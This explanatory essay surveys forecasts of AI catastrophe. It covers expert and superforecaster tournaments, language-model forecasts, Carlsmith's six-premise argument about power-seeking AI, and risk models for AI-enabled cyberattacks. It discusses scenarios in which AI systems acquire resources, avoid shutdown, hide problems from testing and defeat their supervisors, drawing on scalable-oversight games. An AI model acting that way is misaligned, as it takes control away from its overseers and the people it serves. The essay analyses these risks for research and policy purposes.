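Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, with either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not only because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI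 risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, and concentrated on those that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests what AI systems can do on their own, would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This wording still left room for argument. A reader of the results asked whether a system would qualify by renting space for spare copies from several cloud companies, or would have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

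The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to this question to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore did not depend on what the group expected to see by 2030.

The institute measured how useful each question was by comparing it with an oracle that could reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half the people on each side, the best question was at least 5 to 10% as useful as the oracle. In one of the institute's examples of such a question, a concerned participant starts with a 25% estimate and gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, she lowers her estimate to 6.2%, and if not, she raises it to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these estimates average 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%. The average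 has to equal her starting estimate, because if she already expected to become less worried, she should lower her estimate now.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The institute asked how likely it was that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

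These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. A test result in 2029 would not overturn either starting point. For both groups, one of the more informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because a colleague's change of mind would suggest important new evidence.

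Some sceptics objected to being called sceptics. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. On that view, the difference between 0.12% and 20% might matter less for policy than it appears to.

### Questions with earlier answers

If the answers to most near-term questions would barely change estimates of extinction risk, it helps to know which would change them most. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find these questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would greatly change that number and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

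The result is a tree in which an early event splits the future into two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't, and later events can split each branch again. Each branch ends with the person's probability of extinction if the future follows it. The 10% rule can apply within a branch, so an event that is unlikely overall may still count if it is plausible once an earlier event has happened.

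The interviews produced 75 questions with precise conditions. One was whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will cause serious administrative harm, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their probability of extinction after a yes or a no. McCaslin and colleagues call the expected size of this revision the value of information. It is low even for a shocking event if that event is almost certain not to happen.

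They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, was worth 6.34% as much as knowing the final outcome. The election question and its alternatives scored 3.55%. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and a well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

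Those scores come from eight fairly sceptical people making quick judgements about very small probabilities, so the factor of nine could easily be different with another eight. The experts learned more from questions about whether researchers had succeeded in making AI do what people intend, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. This makes it difficult to find an early warning that would convince everyone. For example, an expert might see a failed safety test as a timely warning, but a superforecaster waiting for deaths would learn little from it.

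### The 2026 expert panel

The tournament and the collaboration each recorded opinions at a single point in time. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in regular rounds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years, under two assumptions about progress by 2030. The first is slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and the second is rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute has also published forecasts that don't assume any particular speed of progress.

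| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 |

These are the experts' median answers. The institute's headline was that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the factor for 2030 is 12.5.

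Neither factor measures the effect of speed alone, because a world in which AI advances very quickly probably differs in other ways too, such as having weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies, and a conditional forecast includes those effects too. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought speed itself was dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

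Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the typical expert attributed about 30% of the risk to AI. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. By that standard, a pandemic might count as an AI catastrophe even if AI played only a minor part in it.

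The panel gave its highest figures for a far smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, superforecasters at 70%, and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

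The catastrophe question requires about 16 million times as many deaths as the question about fifty deaths, so the 62% and the 2% for 2050 don't conflict. The smaller event is more practical to forecast, because people can see whether it happens and keep forecasting afterwards.

Exact definitions matter even for much less dramatic questions. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

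In an article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026, Bloomberg called the institute's polls the best attempt it knew of to estimate the risk. The article said that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started asking language models for forecasts as well. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from four of the most capable models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the institute publishes the median.

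On 10 September the models' forecasts for the chance of AI causing the death of at least 10% of the world's population were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's column of 23 September gives less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. His second figure may be lower because the forecasts are updated weekly. The launch figures are higher than those of the human experts, who gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same years.

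For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, was 6%, so three of the four were between 4.5% and 7.5%. That is fairly close agreement, but two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can find the same articles online, including the institute's own expert forecasts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, as it was for the 241 models that Kauk questioned.

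The argument for considering AI models' forecasts is that models have become good forecasters. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, analysts at the forecasting site Metaculus were sceptical of earlier claims like this, because researchers had often tested models on past events and the models could have had access to the answers. That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, in which entrants predict events that haven't happened yet. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the cup on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth.

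AIRO's conditional forecasts deserve less confidence than its ordinary ones. Each model's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42 when it assumed that AI would advance faster over the next six months than it had forecast. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

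### From short questions to long ones

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but the year 2100 is about 27,000 days away. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review that found no good data on whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts.

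By September 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
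| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but anyone who underestimates how fast AI will advance will tend to miss all four. The misses are therefore closer to a single mistake, which would favour the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1, and only on how fast AI improves. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, is valid only if the four are separate pieces of evidence.

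The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which happened to make them more accurate on AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

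The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. It found no significant link for AI or any of the other risks, so readers can't use the short-range results to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. However, 38 questions on several subjects are a small sample, and a link could still appear in the questions due later.

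The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which could explain some of the gap between their estimate of extinction risk and the experts'. But they also thought that people were more likely to survive very advanced AI than the experts did. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level AI, or AI with a similarly large effect on the economy, would arrive by 2070, their probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to about 1.5%, half the experts' 3%.

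*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The typical respondent didn't expect models to match such a team until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models had already done so when the respondents answered.

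The experts might have been wrong about how much that ability mattered, so this doesn't prove that the risk was 1.5%. But it shows that a conditional forecast can be more useful than an overall one, because readers could see which number the experts now had to defend. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

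More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, anyone who had trusted the two groups equally should favour the experts by 9 to 1 on how soon such AI arrives. If he hasn't, they should favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

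## Models that break an AI catastrophe into steps

The tournament's forecasters could reach their figures for 2100 by any method, so readers can't tell from 0.38% and 3% where the two groups' reasoning differed. An analyst can show where people disagree by dividing the catastrophe into steps and giving each a probability, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents. For AI, however, most of these probabilities are judgements.

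### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives take power away from people by 2070. Carlsmith was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which later funded the eight-week debate between AI sceptics and worried experts. His argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well enough to recognise this has a reason to acquire money, computing capacity or influence, and to stop people from taking them back. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

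He divided the argument into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is why he could multiply them.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, carry out plans of their own, and understand what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
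| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
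| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the premises requires anyone to die, so his 5% is for a different event than the 3% that AI experts in the tournament gave for extinction.

Carlsmith spent most of his effort on the middle four of the six numbers. He took the first from forecasts of AI progress that he doesn't discuss, and admits that he hadn't thought very much about the last. He gave the third premise only 40% because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and because he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the system was hiding them.

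The $1 trillion in the fourth premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and far less than the $16 trillion that Covid cost the United States by one estimate. He thought that less careful developers would take the risk and others would follow to avoid falling behind, but he also expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. The fifth premise requires an expensive disaster to grow until everything is lost, even though governments would have every reason to act after a disaster of that size.

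Carlsmith wrote that his numbers "should be held very lightly". When he put in low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He would also have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit one of the premises, such as one caused by a dangerous system that somebody deploys even though it doesn't look attractive. He tried to account in his figures for two general doubts, that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it.

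In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% each would be enough to double the overall estimate.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them, including philosophers and AI researchers, let the foundation publish their comments. The table compares the probabilities of nine of these reviewers with Carlsmith's. The last column gives each reviewer's stated total, which some did not get by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

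| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Existential catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
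| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, merged several of the steps and estimated at least 77%, more than three million times the philosopher David Thorstad's figure. Two steps account for most of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's. Thorstad wanted more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power could be permanent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of those steps and kept his own numbers for the rest, his estimate would have been about 0.7%.

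The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but thought a great deal would go wrong if they did. The engineer expected the systems to be possible, but thought people would catch the problems before they did serious damage. If the systems do become possible by 2070, Wallace's figures imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%.

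Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters do the same exercise, and 21 of them reviewed the argument. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their median for all six premises together was 1%. The final 40% is partly an ethical judgement about whether a future controlled by AI systems would be bad, and a good forecasting record isn't enough to show that such a judgement is right.

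Their answers also depended on the wording. They gave an 80% chance that the kind of systems Carlsmith describes would be possible by 2070, but a 40% chance that "artificial general intelligence" would exist by then. Carlsmith's definition is easier to meet, but reading his first premise as the arrival of general intelligence would still halve the probability of that premise, and with it the total.

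### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, thinks long chains like this make the final estimate too low. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists the steps an outcome needs, gives each one a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number, even if the outcome was quite likely. Carlsmith cites the objection and lists three biases that could cause the mistake.

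The first is estimating later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and all three depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The two possibilities are equally likely. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct probability is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

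To reach 36.5% by multiplication, a forecaster would have to give the first step 50%, the second 82% and the third 89%. The later figures are higher because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control. Few people raise their estimates that much when they imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Raising them too little is the same mistake as treating two pumps as independent when one mechanic could have set both wrongly.

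People are also reluctant to assign a probability as high as 99%. Ten steps at 95% each multiply to about 60%, whereas ten at 99% multiply to about 90%, so an analyst who won't go above 95% lowers the answer just by dividing the story into more steps. The last bias is forgetting other routes to catastrophe. If the disaster can happen without one of the premises, the product is only a lower bound, and Carlsmith says this is true of his estimate.

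Soares's version of the complaint is about which outcome gets broken into a long list of requirements. One could instead list everything that has to go right for humanity to keep control. If there were six such things with an 80% chance each, the chance that all six go right would be 26%, and catastrophe would look like the default outcome. This calculation is just as valid, and the same biases would make its estimate of the risk too high.

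Carlsmith replies that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes do need many things to happen, and someone who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook that. He also reworked the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, and restated it in terms of things going well. He got about 5% each time. This is a weak test, as he more or less concedes, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

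The reviewers' answers are slightly better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who shared Yudkowsky's worry, gave figures that multiply to 44% but put the total at 65%. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the whole chain. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but neither proves that the fallacy caused it. Kokotajlo may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover, and the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products.

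### Why most of the possible risks may be low

A health economist made nearly the opposite criticism in an entry for a 2022 essay competition. He argued that people who multiply single best guesses overlook how uncertain each guess is, and that accounting for that uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than the average suggests.

The three-step disaster illustrates this if one assumption is changed. Each step's true probability is still either 10% or 90%, but a separate coin toss now decides which, so knowing one step's probability doesn't help predict the others. This gives eight equally likely combinations of probabilities.

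| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, but seven of the eight combinations fall below it and half are under 1%. One step with a low probability makes the whole product small, and a high probability at another step can't offset it, because multiplying by even 100% doesn't raise the product.

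The economist asked 42 readers of online forums about AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, this time with no deadline for the steps to occur. He then used a computer to build 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the figure for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. Ord and two colleagues had used the same method to study why astronomers see no alien civilisations. Just over half of the artificial forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about one in twenty put it at 50% or more. He pooled the odds from these forecasts to get his headline figure of 1.6%.

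Someone who doesn't know which of the eight combinations is the real one should still put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5%, not 1.6%, since a thousand worlds set up by the same coin tosses would have about 125 disasters. Only one of the combinations can be true, so the right way to combine their probabilities is a simple average. Pooling their odds instead gives 3.2%, and anyone who took bets on that basis would lose money. The simple average of the 5,000 artificial forecasts was 9.6%.

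The shuffling is also a problem because respondents who were gloomy about one step tended to be gloomy about others, and drawing each answer from a different person removes that pattern. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. He acknowledged that his method works badly when the steps are related. Both criticisms therefore depend on how closely the steps are related, which nobody has measured for the real steps. In the three-step example, the average chance of disaster is 36.5% if the steps share a cause, as Yudkowsky suspects. If they don't, the average is 12.5%, and the risk is usually much lower than that.

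His argument is stronger as advice about what to study. In the example, learning that a particular step has a 10% probability would cut the risk from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it has a 90% probability would raise the risk to 22.5%. In his survey, the most informative step was whether people could stop an AI system that had already gained substantial resources. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginal experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two. Most of the difference between the two groups' total risk estimates came from this step.

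### Attackers, attempts and losses

Carlsmith's chain covers half a century and the whole of humanity. The organisation SaferAI has tried the step-by-step approach on a much smaller scale, where some of the numbers come from records. AI companies test what a system can do and add safeguards once it passes some level of ability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by arguing that without an estimate of the harm itself, nobody can tell how much these safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

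Their method estimates the expected damage per year from one kind of misuse by multiplying four quantities: the number of people or groups who would attempt it, how often each would try in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The analysts first estimate baseline values for a world with little or no use of AI, and then estimate how an AI system of a given ability would change them.

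In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success to $600,000. None of these figures grows by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples, to $32.4 million a year.

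Errors multiply as well. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16 when all the errors go the same way. When the errors are unrelated, some cancel, and a factor of about four is more typical. The team therefore simulates the total instead of multiplying best guesses. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges, much as Rasmussen's team did with the failure rates of reactor parts. The computer does this separately for each expert before mixing the results, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout, which avoids the shuffling problem.

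Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They took baselines from security firms' data, past cases and expert review. They measured an AI system's ability by its scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for computer security skills. Experts estimated how a system able to solve problems of a given difficulty would change each of the four quantities. With these estimates, analysts can enter a new system's score without questioning the experts again.

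### Asking nine experts, and then language models

Murray and colleagues collect the judgements using a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate. The group then discusses the largest disagreements with a facilitator, everyone estimates again, and the analysts combine the second estimates. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used.

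Nine cybersecurity specialists went through two rounds of this for one of the nine scenarios. Their confidence in judging their own uncertainty varied greatly, so a wide range from one expert and a narrow range from another may not reflect different knowledge. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while damage has no upper limit. Their estimates also spread out further as the benchmark problems got harder, so the link between test scores and harm is least certain for the most capable systems, which regulators would most like to know about. Because expected damage is a mean, a single very high answer can dominate it, as in the surveys.

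Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, and the nine scenarios need a great many estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts with assigned personas. The models' probability estimates were close to the specialists', but their estimates of quantities often implied that AI would make much less difference. Their estimates of the total risk were also lower than the specialists', and the gap grew as the problems got harder. The models gave narrower ranges too, especially for highly capable AI, where there is the least evidence to justify them.

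The comparison covers only one scenario, and the specialists' answers may be wrong too. The models may also have been trained on much of the same text, as Kauk suspected of the models he asked about extinction, so agreement among several personas adds little evidence. One human expert reviewed all the models' estimates of AI's effects for implausible ones, which helps catch absurd answers but is a weak check against a shared bias.

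In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every problem in the benchmarks. All four quantities contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. These findings come mostly from the language models' estimates, because the human panel covered only one scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They published the numbers to help experts find exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith's table is also best used this way.

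### What nobody has validated

People can compare an estimate of annual damage with what happens, which is a great advantage over estimating the chance that civilisation ends. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses. If recorded losses stay flat, its makers know the model needs fixing. Murray and colleagues concede that there is very little data so far on harm traceable to AI. Losses also change for other reasons, such as better defences or more companies reporting attacks, so even a correct prediction would be hard to confirm from a year or two of figures.

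*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unanswered questions about such methods, including how to validate a model, measure its quality and keep track of its assumptions. The list draws on discussion at a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis. Murray and others from SaferAI are among the co-authors, so the list comes partly from people who want the approach to succeed, which if anything makes their admissions more credible. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but according to the paper, there is no consensus on what that is.

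Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from Rasmussen's study but doubt that his methods would work for AI without major changes. Fault trees and event trees depend on analysts being able to say in advance how a system might fail. This is roughly possible for a reactor, whose parts have known functions. But a language model can take on almost any task in almost any setting, nobody can work out its reasoning from its design, and its wrong answers may look like its right ones. Older methods for assessing cybersecurity risk have a similar weakness, because their designers had human attackers in mind, whose abilities change fairly slowly.

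The workshop report discusses one alternative, Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others. They can represent a shared cause explicitly and incorporate new evidence. But a large network needs many conditional probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. Wisakanto and colleagues propose placing each risk in a broad band instead of estimating an exact probability. This avoids some false precision, but an analyst still has to choose the band.

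### Why the pathways don't add up to a total

Adding up the SaferAI figures for different pathways would not give the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the figures are expected losses in dollars. An attack that costs $1 billion every year and an attack with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of costing $1 trillion have the same expected loss, but only the second could be a catastrophe.

The probabilities of different pathways are harder to combine because the pathways overlap, as the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' study did. Jackson and colleagues note that a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT contains many overlapping entries, so adding up their probabilities would count some dangers several times.

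One pathway can also affect another. A damaging wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks might frighten governments into imposing strict controls, which would make Carlsmith's fifth premise less likely. It might instead leave them too disrupted to respond to anything else. An analyst who models each pathway separately has to make assumptions about the rest of the world, and these may contradict each other from one model to the next.

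These models don't cover every pathway to catastrophe. Murray and colleagues choose a limited set of representative scenarios because the full range is too large to cover, and they don't claim that their method works for slow, diffuse harms such as the disruption of employment. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI that does what they want. Combining his 5% with a perfect estimate for cyberattacks would still leave out engineered pandemics, wars and pathways that nobody has thought of.

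## The demand that AI companies calculate their own odds

In May 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses people at everything, before releasing it. He named this probability the Compton constant. "They have to calculate the percentage," he told The Guardian, adding that it wasn't enough for a company to feel good about its system.

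Tegmark argued that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, their consensus would create the "political will" for common safety rules around the world. He wanted odds that would push governments to act, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted odds that would calm the public. His plan works only if the number is high, because a consensus on one in a million would give governments a reason to do nothing.

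Tegmark's own figure is about 90%, and comes from a model of how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The Guardian didn't describe the model, and neither did PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which put the 90% directly under its headline. The number supported a position Tegmark already held, since the institute he co-founded had called for a pause in building powerful AI in 2023.

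### From a model's output to a probability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues had language models play four games in which one player tries to outwit another that is supervising it. They used the results to model what would happen if a trusted system supervised a somewhat stronger one, which then supervised an even stronger one.

They used the Elo scale, which rates chess players, to measure the gap in ability between the first supervisor and the last system. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for each one lost. At that gap, supervision failed 48% of the time in one game and between 86% and 91% of the time in the other three. The 48% is little better than chance, because a supervisor guessing at random in that game would be right half the time.

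To treat any of these figures as the chance of losing control of a real system, one would have to know which game real supervision resembles and how large the gap will be. Nobody knows either. Engels and colleagues are open about this. They describe their games as simplified and warn that in reality a mistake at one stage of supervision might make later mistakes more or less likely. They would treat the output as an estimate of the real probability only after researchers had applied the method to more realistic tests. (They also call the story about Compton apocryphal, and give yet another version of his odds.)

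Even a realistic test would measure only part of the overall probability. The researchers had instructed the supervised player to work against its supervisor, so their result is a conditional probability, the chance that supervision fails if a system tries to defeat it. The overall probability also depends on whether the system would try, and on whether anything else would stop it. Suppose supervision fails 90% of the time, there is a 30% chance that the system would try, and other safeguards fail half the time. The probability of losing control is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. If the last two figures were 90% and 80%, it would be 65%. Games between today's language models don't provide those two figures, so a company would have to estimate them by judgement, as Carlsmith did for his premises.

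The company would also have to specify the period its estimate covers. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which the same chance of permanently losing control recurs at regular intervals. With a 10% chance each year, the probability of still being in control falls below one half after about six and a half years, and with a 1% chance, after about 69. Two companies could both give a Compton constant of 1% and mean very different things if one meant the risk from a single system and the other meant the risk in every year from now on.

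### What companies publish instead

AI companies mostly set limits on what a system can do, and seldom on how likely it is to cause harm. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The companies could define it by estimates of risk or by a model's abilities, and the published policies used abilities. When a model reaches such a limit, called a capability threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

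*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), describes how this worked in the first version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company tested each model in four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on its own) and rated it low, medium, high or critical in each. The highest rating became the overall rating, which determined what OpenAI was allowed to do with the model. A model rated medium in one area and low in the others therefore got the same overall rating as a model rated medium in all four, although the second is presumably more dangerous.

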